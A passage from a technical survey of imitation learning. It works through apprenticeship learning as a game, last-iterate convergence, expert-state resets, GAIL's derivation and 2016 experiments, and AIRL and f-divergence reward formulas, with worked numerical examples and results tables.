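Because nonnegative weights fix the sign of each feature in advance, the learner can beat the expert, as in the earlier example of speed and safety. The guarantee is $J(r^*;\bar\pi)\ge J(r^*;\pi_E)+v^*-\epsilon$, where $v^*$ is the learner's lead over the expert at equilibrium under the worst weights. This lead is never negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the reward player can commit first without changing the value, and the best policy for a known reward does at least as well as the expert.

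Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
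| Multiplicative weights, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, which suggests that the improvement on the bad expert came mostly from the signs of the features rather than from the demonstrations. If the designer is unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing so for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero and removes the advantage over the expert.

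### Why the last policy may never settle

Both algorithms use the whole history of play. Suppose instead that each player makes a best response to the other's latest move, meaning the move that is best if the other stays put. In the three-action example, with any rewards between −1 and 1 and ties going to the earlier letter, this happens:

| Round | Learner | Worst reward for A, B, C | Gap per step |
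|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1, −1, −1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1, 1, 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1, −1, 1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | −1, 1, 1 | 0.6 |

The learner then switches between A and B forever. Averaging its policies does not help, because the average approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0), which also has a gap of 0.6.

If the reward player now chooses the worst reward for the average of all the learner's policies so far, including the first, the next ten best responses are A, B, A, A, A, C, A, A, B, A. These seven As, two Bs and one C match the expert's mix exactly. The tenth policy on its own still has a gap of 0.6. In general, the reward player also needs a regularising term to guarantee low regret, because its choice can otherwise swing too far from round to round.

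What one can prove depends on which player follows the no-regret rule. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, call a method dual if the reward player does so and the policy player makes best responses. In that case the argument above covers only the mixture. In a primal method the roles are reversed: the policy player has low regret, and the reward player picks the worst reward for each policy in turn. The expert would have had a gap of zero in every round, so the learner's largest gaps must be small on average. At least one policy in the sequence then has a small gap of its own, and measuring the gaps reveals which. (The paper lists Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal, although its pseudocode puts the no-regret rule on the reward side.)

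Neither argument covers the last policy, a limitation that arises in zero-sum games generally. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) recall in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that when both players use no-regret rules, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium, but the strategies they play may cycle or behave chaotically. One remedy is optimism, which counts the latest observation twice, as a forecast of the next one, though the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can still converge arbitrarily slowly. Another is regularisation, which makes the last strategies converge, but to the equilibrium of a slightly altered game.

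Cai and colleagues got around this by having the players use the running averages of one learning procedure as their actual strategies in another. With $d$ actions per player, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $(\log d)/T$. The method requires a payoff that is linear in each player's strategy. The return gap meets this condition if the policy player chooses an occupancy measure, but it is not linear in the weights of a neural network, so the result does not directly apply to how people train imitation policies today.

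### Small steps instead of best responses

Best responses also take a lot of computation in large environments, because each one requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. For small environments, Syed, Bowling and Schapire found in 2008 that a single linear program over occupancy measures, with a variable for every state-action pair, solves the game with nonnegative weights.

Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, worked directly on a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a neural network. They compute the worst reward $f^*$ for the current policy and take one gradient step under it. With rewards in place of their costs, the gradient of the supremum loss is

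$$\nabla_\theta\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal R}G(\pi_\theta,f)=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q^{\pi_\theta}_{f^*}(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $Q^{\pi_\theta}_{f^*}$ is the action value under $f^*$, now with discounting. Moving against this gradient makes actions with high values more likely. The worst reward $f^*$ also depends on $\theta$, but the formula needs no term for this because $f^*$ already maximises the gap, so a small change in $f^*$ changes the gap only to second order.

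In the three-action example, the worst reward with weights of length at most 1 is (0.80, −0.27, −0.53). If the policy is a softmax over three adjustable scores, one step of size 1 along the per-step gradient raises the learner's probability of A from 0.4 to 0.51 and lowers that of C more than that of B. The gap falls from 0.374 to 0.243. A best response would instead always choose A, which would bring the gap back to 0.374.

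Estimates of this gradient from sampled runs are very noisy, so Ho and colleagues adapted trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the action probabilities can change in one step. Within each step, they recalculate the worst reward as the policy changes, reusing the same sampled runs. For linear rewards, a formula gives the worst reward, so recalculating it adds almost nothing to the running time. There is no such formula when the reward is a neural network, and later methods take gradient steps on the reward as well as the policy.

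Gradient steps have a weaker guarantee because they lead only to a local minimum. This made little difference in Ho and colleagues' gridworlds, where the policies reached at least 98% of the performance of those from the linear program. With 65,536 states, training took about 4 minutes, compared with 10 for the linear program. On a simulated highway, where the learner saw 610 sensor readings, it imitated an aggressive driver more closely than an evasive one. It drove at 148 km/h against the aggressive driver's 158, but at only 110 against the evasive driver's 150.

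Stronger guarantees exist in special cases. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that alternating updates reach the unique equilibrium when the environment is linear and the costs are quadratic. Using neural networks introduces additional instabilities.

### Starting from the expert's states

Smaller steps do not remove the need to explore. Swamy and colleagues show that, in the worst case, both primal and dual methods need on the order of $|A|^T$ trial steps, for $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps, to bring the imitation gap below half of the best possible return. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that much of this search is wasted. If the reward player assigns +1 to both the expert's leaf and another leaf of a tree, the learner may search the whole tree for the other leaf, even though following the expert would be enough.

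Swamy and colleagues solve this by starting the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms works backwards. It first learns what to do at the last time step, in states the expert visited at that step, then fixes this policy and learns the step before, and so on to the beginning. Each stage involves a single decision, played against the worst reward, and the number of trial steps needed grows with $T^3|A|^2$ instead of exponentially.

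But the learner now practises in states that it may not reach on its own, so in the worst case the imitation gap is quadratic in $T$, as it is for behavioural cloning. The learner still has an advantage over cloning because it sees the consequences of its own later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues describe a track with three rows, where the expert stays in the middle and the reward comes from staying in the top two. Suppose that on the second of 100 steps, the learner's policy slips down a row with probability 0.1 and never climbs back. A clone copies the expert by going straight on the first step, and loses 9.9 steps of reward on average. A learner that has practised with its own later policy moves up on the first step, so a slip only takes it to the middle row and it loses no reward.

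The practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some episodes from expert states and others from ordinary starting states. In 2023 experiments, it learned faster than the standard method on four of five simulated tasks. An even mix worked best for walking robots, while expert starts alone worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder.

Expert starts complicate dual methods. A learner that practises only around the expert's states may miss the optimal policy for the current reward, and the no-regret proof used that optimality. But the proof needs only $G(\pi_t,f_t)\le 0$, which means that the learner does at least as well as the expert under the current reward. Dual versions can therefore still work, although an earlier draft of the paper had concluded that they would not. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the condition further. The learner must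 do as well as the expert only on average over the rounds, and any shortfall is added to the bound.

Methods without resets can therefore qualify too, which matters because nobody can put a physical robot into an arbitrary state halfway through a movement. HyPE, one of Ren and colleagues' algorithms, mixes the expert's transitions into the data from which the learner estimates action values. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) does much the same and also uses the expert's next action when estimating values on the expert's states. Ren and colleagues' other algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment and performs the resets inside it. In a large maze where the earlier interactive methods scored zero, HyPER beat behavioural cloning without real resets. It matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE needed, even though HyPE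 had real resets there.

All this assumes that the learner can do what the expert does. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*. A humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get that far, so practising from there is wasted. They show that in the worst case no efficient algorithm exists without further assumptions, even if the learner can query the expert. If the learner's policies can come close to the best available improvement at the expert's states, the loss from being unable to match the expert grows at most linearly with the horizon under their algorithm. They recommend adding practice states that the learner can reach, for example from recordings of a less skilled robot with the same body. Their bound is for the average of the learned policies, but the algorithm returns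 the one with the lowest validation error.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) abandons the alternation between reward and policy updates. It fits a diffusion policy, a type of generative model, to the demonstrations and estimates the expert's action values from it, then trains each remaining component once. The reward step involves no learner, so the method no longer maximises a return gap. Ren and colleagues objected to earlier methods based on action values because those values depend on how the environment responds as well as on the reward, so recordings from cars with different tyre friction could give inconsistent answers. The same concern seems to apply here.

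## How GAIL turns the gap into a classifier

Apprenticeship learning keeps the return gap finite by restricting rewards to weighted sums of features with bounded weights. Ho and Ermon looked for a penalty that would allow almost any reward and still keep the gap finite. They derived their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from a general theorem about running inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

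### Entropy as a tie-breaker

The theorem starts from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed. Many policies can have the same feature averages as the expert. The principle of maximum entropy says to choose the most random one, since anything less random would assume something that the data do not show. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the causal entropy of a policy as

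$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the policy's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. The entropy of whole trajectories would also count the randomness of the environment. An action that leads to one of two states with equal probability would then earn a bonus of $\log 2$, even if the policy always takes that action. The method would therefore favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

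Maximising causal entropy subject to matching the expert's feature averages is a constrained optimisation problem, so each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty for violating it. Gleave and Toyer show that these multipliers are the weights of a reward function. The learner that solves the problem maximises the sum of its causal entropy and its return under that reward.

In the three-action example, the policy that maximises average reward plus entropy plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)}$. The reward $(\log 0.7,\log 0.2,\log 0.1)$, or about $(-0.36,-1.61,-2.30)$, therefore makes the expert's mix the best policy. Without the entropy term, the expert's mix would be optimal only if all three actions had the same reward. The entropy term also lets us model the expert's occasional bad actions as random mistakes.

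### The theorem behind GAIL

Ho and Ermon allow any reward function and subtract a convex penalty $\psi(r)$. Convex means that the penalty on a blend of two rewards is never more than the same blend of their penalties. In terms of rewards, their version of inverse reinforcement learning is

$$\max_r\;\Big\{J(r;\pi_E)-\max_\pi\big[J(r;\pi)+H(\pi)\big]-\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with the policy that maximizes return plus an entropy bonus. Reinforcement learning then finds that policy. Multiplying every term by $1-\gamma$ turns returns into per-step averages without changing the solutions, so from here on the entropy $H$ and the reward regularizer $\psi$ are also scaled this way.

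The theorem describes the resulting policy using the convex conjugate of the penalty,

$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_r\Big\{\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

If $x$ is $\rho_E-\rho_\pi$, the sum is the return gap per step, so $\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)$ is the largest value of the gap minus the penalty. In the three-action example, the differences are $(0.3,-0.1,-0.2)$. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared rewards, the best reward equals these differences. The gap is then 0.14 and the penalty is 0.07, so the conjugate is 0.07.

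The theorem is that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives the policy

$$\arg\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-H(\pi).$$

Ho and Ermon write $\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)$ because they use costs, which reverse the sign.

To prove it, they treat the two steps as a game with payoff

$$L(\rho,r)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)-H(\rho),$$

where one player chooses an occupancy measure $\rho$ to lower the payoff and the other chooses a reward to raise it. Inverse reinforcement learning solves the game with the reward player committing first. The formula in the theorem solves it with the policy player committing first. For a fixed reward the payoff is convex in $\rho$, and for a fixed $\rho$ it is concave in the reward, so a minimax theorem says that the order makes no difference to the value. Both versions therefore lead to the same saddle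 point. Causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so only one $\rho$ is a best response to the reward at that point, and the two policies must be the same.

One can therefore skip finding a reward and minimise the penalised gap directly. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and allows any form of reward. One reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper asked for the conditions under which strong duality holds, and another found it unclear whether the theory carried over entirely to continuous spaces. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) also links the exchange of order to an unrestricted set of costs. The functions that a fixed neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set, so the theorem motivates the practical algorithm but does not guarantee that it works.

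### From exact matching to the supremum loss

If $\psi$ is constant, the conjugate is infinite unless the two occupancy measures are equal. The learner must then match the expert exactly, which is impractical with a finite sample of demonstrations.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that two policies with the same occupancy measure agree in every state they visit but may differ elsewhere. A lone learner never reaches those other states, but in a game with several agents, an opponent may be able to steer the learner into them. The loss can then grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, even though the occupancy measures match exactly.

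At the other extreme, $\psi$ is an indicator: zero for rewards in a fixed class $\mathcal R$ and infinite for all others. The reward player then has to stay in the class and pays nothing within it, so

$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r],$$

which is the supremum loss. The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire are both of this kind, with an entropy term added.

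### A penalty that produces a classifier

GAIL's penalty is finite for every reward function that is positive everywhere:

$$\psi_{GA}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\,r-\log(1-e^{-r})\,\big].$$

GAIL's regularizer depends on the reward only at pairs that the expert visits. At each of these pairs, the penalty goes to infinity as the reward $r$ approaches zero, reaches its minimum of $\log 4$ at $r=\log 2$, and grows almost one for one with $r$ when $r$ is large. Because the regularizer averages this penalty over the demonstrations, it adapts to the data, whereas an indicator is the same for every data set.

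Subtracting this penalty from the return gap cancels the expert's average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]-\psi_{GA}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log(1-e^{-r})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r].$$

Now write the reward as $r=-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. Then $1-e^{-r}=D$, and the expression becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D)].$$

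This is the objective of logistic classification, so the reward player is now a discriminator, a model trained to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's. $D$ is the probability it gives to a pair having come from the expert. The objective is the average log-probability of the correct label on expert pairs plus the same average on learner pairs.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, find the best discriminator by setting the derivative to zero at each pair separately, which gives

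$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

For the three-action example:

| Action | Expert | Learner | Best D | Reward −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.636 | 1.012 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.288 |

With the best discriminator, the objective equals $2\,\mathrm{JS}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)-\log 4$. Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

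$$\mathrm{JS}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho_E+\rho_\pi),$$

and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. The divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal. In the example it is about 0.052 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ho and Ermon leave out the two halves, so their formula gives 0.104.

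GAIL maximises the return gap minus a penalty, so the result differs from the supremum loss. The reward in the table has a gap of 0.195 per step and a penalty of 1.477, which is 0.091 above the minimum penalty of $\log 4$. Subtracting 0.091 from 0.195 gives 0.104, which is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Multiplying the reward by ten would raise the gap to 1.95 and the penalty to 8.40. Adding a constant to the reward changes the penalty but not the gap. With the penalty, neither the scale nor the level of the reward is arbitrary any longer.

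A small divergence still guarantees a small return gap. By Pinsker's inequality, the L1 distance between the occupancy measures is at most $\sqrt{8\,\mathrm{JS}}$, and that distance is the largest gap per step under rewards between −1 and 1. In the example, the bound is 0.644 and the true value is 0.6. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the divergence, so with $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of 0.0001 still allows the learner's return to be about 2.8 below the expert's.

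Ho and Ermon show that the same construction gives other divergences when used with other classification losses. AIRL, a later method, uses a different reward formula.

### The training loop

The algorithm replaces both players with neural networks and trains them in turn:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, to raise $D$ on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.
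3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and take one policy step under that reward, plus $\lambda$ times the entropy.

For the last step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation, as Ho and colleagues had done for linear rewards. In the three-action example, a plain gradient step of size 1 on a softmax policy, with the best discriminator, changes the learner's probabilities from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to about (0.45, 0.28, 0.26) and reduces the divergence from 0.052 to 0.036.

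The original GAIL paper uses the opposite labels, so its $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner, and the policy minimises the cost $\log D$. In the example, the best discriminator would then be (0.364, 0.6, 0.75), and the rewards would not change. Code and papers use both conventions, and mixing them up reverses the learning signal.

GAIL takes its name from generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In these networks, a generator learns to produce samples, such as images, that a discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. In GAIL, the policy is the generator and its state-action pairs are the samples. An image generator can receive gradients directly through the discriminator, but GAIL's samples also depend on an environment whose workings the learner does not know. The learner therefore treats the discriminator's output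 as a reward and learns by trial and error. One reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper warned that GAIL would probably have the same training difficulties as generative adversarial networks, and that the discriminator's unbounded signal could make the policy gradient very noisy.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were the classic problems of balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used the MuJoCo physics simulator. In one of these, Reacher, an arm moves to a target. The other five involved walking or running, including a humanoid with 376 observation dimensions and 17 action dimensions. Experts trained on the true rewards supplied the demonstrations, with about 50 state-action pairs from each trajectory.

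The three baselines were behavioural cloning, feature matching and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning. The last two used the reward classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire, respectively, with Ho and colleagues' policy-gradient algorithm. They had the same policy network and the same amount of practice in the environment as GAIL, so comparing them with GAIL mostly tests the choice of reward class. The table shows the average scores with the fewest demonstrations tried on each task, and higher is better.

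| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | 1 | −75 | −131 | −133 | −81 | −77 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | −99 | −137 | −101 | −115 | −102 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4 | −11 | – | – | −67 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
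| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

The advantage of a flexible reward is clearest on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. On Ant, both methods with linear rewards did worse than a random policy, which scores −70, even with more demonstrations. Cloning improved with more data on several tasks. With 25 demonstrations it reached 3,384 on Hopper, close to GAIL's 3,561, but on Humanoid it reached only 5,661 with 240 demonstrations.

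Some baselines outscored GAIL in some settings. Feature matching was slightly ahead on Mountain Car with 1, 4 and 10 demonstrations and on Acrobot with 10, although the paper's text says that GAIL always beat the baselines on the classic tasks. These differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The game-theoretic method was slightly ahead on Walker with four demonstrations. On Reacher with four demonstrations, GAIL was far behind cloning and did worse than random actions, which score −43. An entropy weight of $\lambda=0.001$ improved GAIL's score to −32, which was still far behind cloning. With 18 demonstrations, cloning scored −4.8 and the best GAIL setting scored −5.0.

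"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" used the entropy term only on the Reacher task, although the term is central to the theorem. Setting $\lambda=0$ leaves only the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the objective, and an exact match still minimizes it if the learner can achieve one.

The results for the larger robots deserve some caution because the paper reports only the spread over 50 test runs, which does not show how much the outcome varies between training runs. For the classic tasks and Reacher, the averages cover seven policies trained from different random starting points. One reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper complained that the evaluation became coarser as the problems became more interesting.

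GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. It used 1.5 million state-action pairs on each classic control task, 25 million on each of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that this was comparable to the amount of interaction the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. They suggested saving time by starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning, but did not test this.

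### GAIL as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with GAIL, and how well it does depends heavily on the test. Chirra and colleagues kept the classifier but had a language model search for a better formula for turning its output into a reward. They ran the search on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders, where GAIL's formula was the best of the four designed by people and the new formula improved on its return by 12.5%. Across three such games, GAIL's formula still beat the new one in two of the five regularisation settings they tried for the classifier. One of these was no regularisation, where GAIL's formula scored 0.85 and the new one 0.80.

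GAIL looks far worse in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). With one demonstration on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker and Ant, GAIL averaged 1.9 and the new method 99, on a scale where the demonstrators averaged 106. But each method had only 1 million practice samples, a twenty-fifth of what GAIL used on each of these tasks in 2016, so the result is weak evidence of what GAIL can do with its original number of samples. It does show that GAIL learns slowly, because an older adversarial method based on the Wasserstein distance averaged 90 with the same data and practice.

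Two smaller comparisons also gave mixed results. In the robot manipulation tests of *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), GAIL was the best method at placing an object on a shelf, but its training was unstable and its success rate low on every other task. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) applied GAIL to groups of robots. GAIL learned to gather the swarm from trained policies' demonstrations, but it barely improved on random starting policies when the task was to spread out. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also note that GAIL cannot handle demonstrations that mix several distinct behaviours. An extension called InfoGAIL adds a variable that selects among them.

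For humanoid robots, GAIL now competes with motion tracking, which rewards the learner at every step for staying close to a recorded movement. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a simulated Unitree H1 robot, using 12 recorded movements and five training runs for each. GAIL's median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times that of tracking. This is partly expected, because the test measured closeness to the recording, which the tracking reward targets directly. Al-Hafez and colleagues consider GAIL useful when the robot need not follow the recording frame by frame and nobody has written a reward for the task. Their software includes GAIL mainly as a baseline and as a starting point for hybrids such as adversarial motion priors, which combine a GAIL-like discriminator for the style of movement with an ordinary reward for the task.

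## AIRL and the choice of reward passed to the policy

Once GAIL's learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so it contains no information about the expert's reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) builds the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator, so a reward function remains after training. AIRL also passes a different reward to the policy from GAIL's. Many formulas can turn a discriminator's output into a reward, but not all of them push the learner towards the expert.

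### Fitting a reward model with a discriminator

The maximum-entropy model of an expert, in its simplest form, gives a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $f(\tau)$ the probability

$$p_f(\tau)=\frac{e^{f(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{f}$ over all trajectories that the environment allows. One more unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Fitting the model means choosing $f$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, and the gradient for doing so is

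$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla f]-\mathbb{E}_{p_f}[\nabla f].$$

It raises the reward of the expert's trajectories and lowers the reward of trajectories that are likely under the model. Computing $Z$ exactly is infeasible because it would require listing every trajectory. An earlier method, guided cost learning, trained a policy to produce trajectories and estimated $Z$ as the average of $e^{f(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ over these trajectories, where $q(\tau)$ is the policy's probability of producing $\tau$.

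Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that a discriminator can do the same job. In the formula for the best discriminator, the policy's probability of a trajectory is known, so they filled it in and put the reward model in place of the expert's probability:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{e^{f(\tau)}/Z}{e^{f(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}.$$

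Finn and colleagues proved three facts about training this discriminator with the usual logistic loss. The best $Z$ is the kind of estimate that guided cost learning uses, with the demonstrations mixed into the samples. With that $Z$, the gradient for $f$ is the same as in guided cost learning. A policy that maximises $\log D-\log(1-D)$ also maximises its return under $f$ plus its entropy. The best $f$ does not depend on the policy, and they thought this might make training more stable, but their paper has no experiments.

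### From whole trajectories to single steps

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented the idea and found that scoring whole trajectories worked badly. A trajectory's probability is a product over its steps, so small differences multiply. If the model and the policy differ by 10% at each of 100 steps, the ratio of their probabilities can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few trajectories dominate any average. Each demonstration also counts as only one training example, and they found that the discriminator easily overfitted.

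AIRL therefore scores single state-action pairs:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is the logit of this discriminator, which simplifies to

$$\log D(s,a)-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the learner again maximises its return under $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

When the learner matches the expert, the best $D$ is one half, which requires $f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. This is the expert's advantage function. An expert who maximises return plus entropy picks actions in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where the action value $Q$ includes future entropy bonuses. Hence $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, with $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ as the value of the state. In the three-action example, $f$ is the same reward that made the expert's mix optimal once the entropy term was added. (The full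 AIRL method splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term, in the hope that the reward will still be useful in other environments.)

The move to single steps weakens the 2016 result. Fu and colleagues' proof that the discriminator fits the maximum-entropy model assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current $f$. Until it is, the best $f$ is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ plus the log of the ratio of the expert's state visitation frequency to the learner's, so it depends on the learner. The three-action example doesn't show this dependence because it has only one state.

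Fu and colleagues compared the two versions with GAIL, using 50 demonstrations and averaging over five runs:

| Task | Expert | Whole trajectories | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,811.2 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 |

Scoring single steps made a large difference. Replacing GAIL's reward with AIRL's made little difference, but both methods performed so close to the expert that these tasks could hardly have revealed a gap between them.

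### From a divergence to a reward

GAIL and AIRL belong to one family. Let $w=\rho_\pi/\rho_E$ be the learner's occupancy of a pair relative to the expert's. An f-divergence has the form

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\;g\big(w(s,a)\big),$$

where $g$ is convex and $g(1)=0$. (The usual letter is $f$, which here stands for the reward.) If the learner visits a pair slightly more often, the divergence changes at the rate $g'(w)$. A policy that takes a small step under the reward $-g'(w)$ therefore reduces the divergence. The best discriminator supplies $w$, because its logit is $-\log w$.

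In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu worked out which divergence each existing method minimises. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues did the same in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019). AIRL minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$, for which $g(w)=w\log w$ and the reward $-g'(w)$ is the logit minus 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives GAIL's reward in the same way, up to a constant. Total variation gives a reward of $+\tfrac12$ wherever the expert goes more often than the learner and $-\tfrac12$ wherever it goes less often. This is half the worst reward in $[-1,1]$, so total variation is both an f-divergence and a supremum loss.

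Because $g$ is convex, $-g'(w)$ never rises as $w$ grows, so any formula that increases with the logit corresponds to some divergence. One such formula, $\log D$, has a divergence with no common name. Researchers often mislabel $\log D$. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes it as a natural choice absent from the literature, but Ghasemipour and colleagues had already given it as GAIL's reward. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) also gives it as GAIL's reward, but then uses the logit for both GAIL and AIRL.

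The table applies four formulas to the three-action example. The learner's softmax policy starts with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the last column shows them after one gradient step of size 1. FAIRL is Ghasemipour and colleagues' own method, and $\ell$ is the logit.

| Formula | Reward for A, B, C | Learner after one step |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL: $\ell$ | 0.560, −0.405, −1.099 | 0.52, 0.27, 0.22 |
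| GAIL: $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.012, 0.511, 0.288 | 0.45, 0.28, 0.26 |
| $\log D$ | −0.452, −0.916, −1.386 | 0.46, 0.29, 0.25 |
| FAIRL: $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | −0.979, 0.270, 0.366 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.36 |

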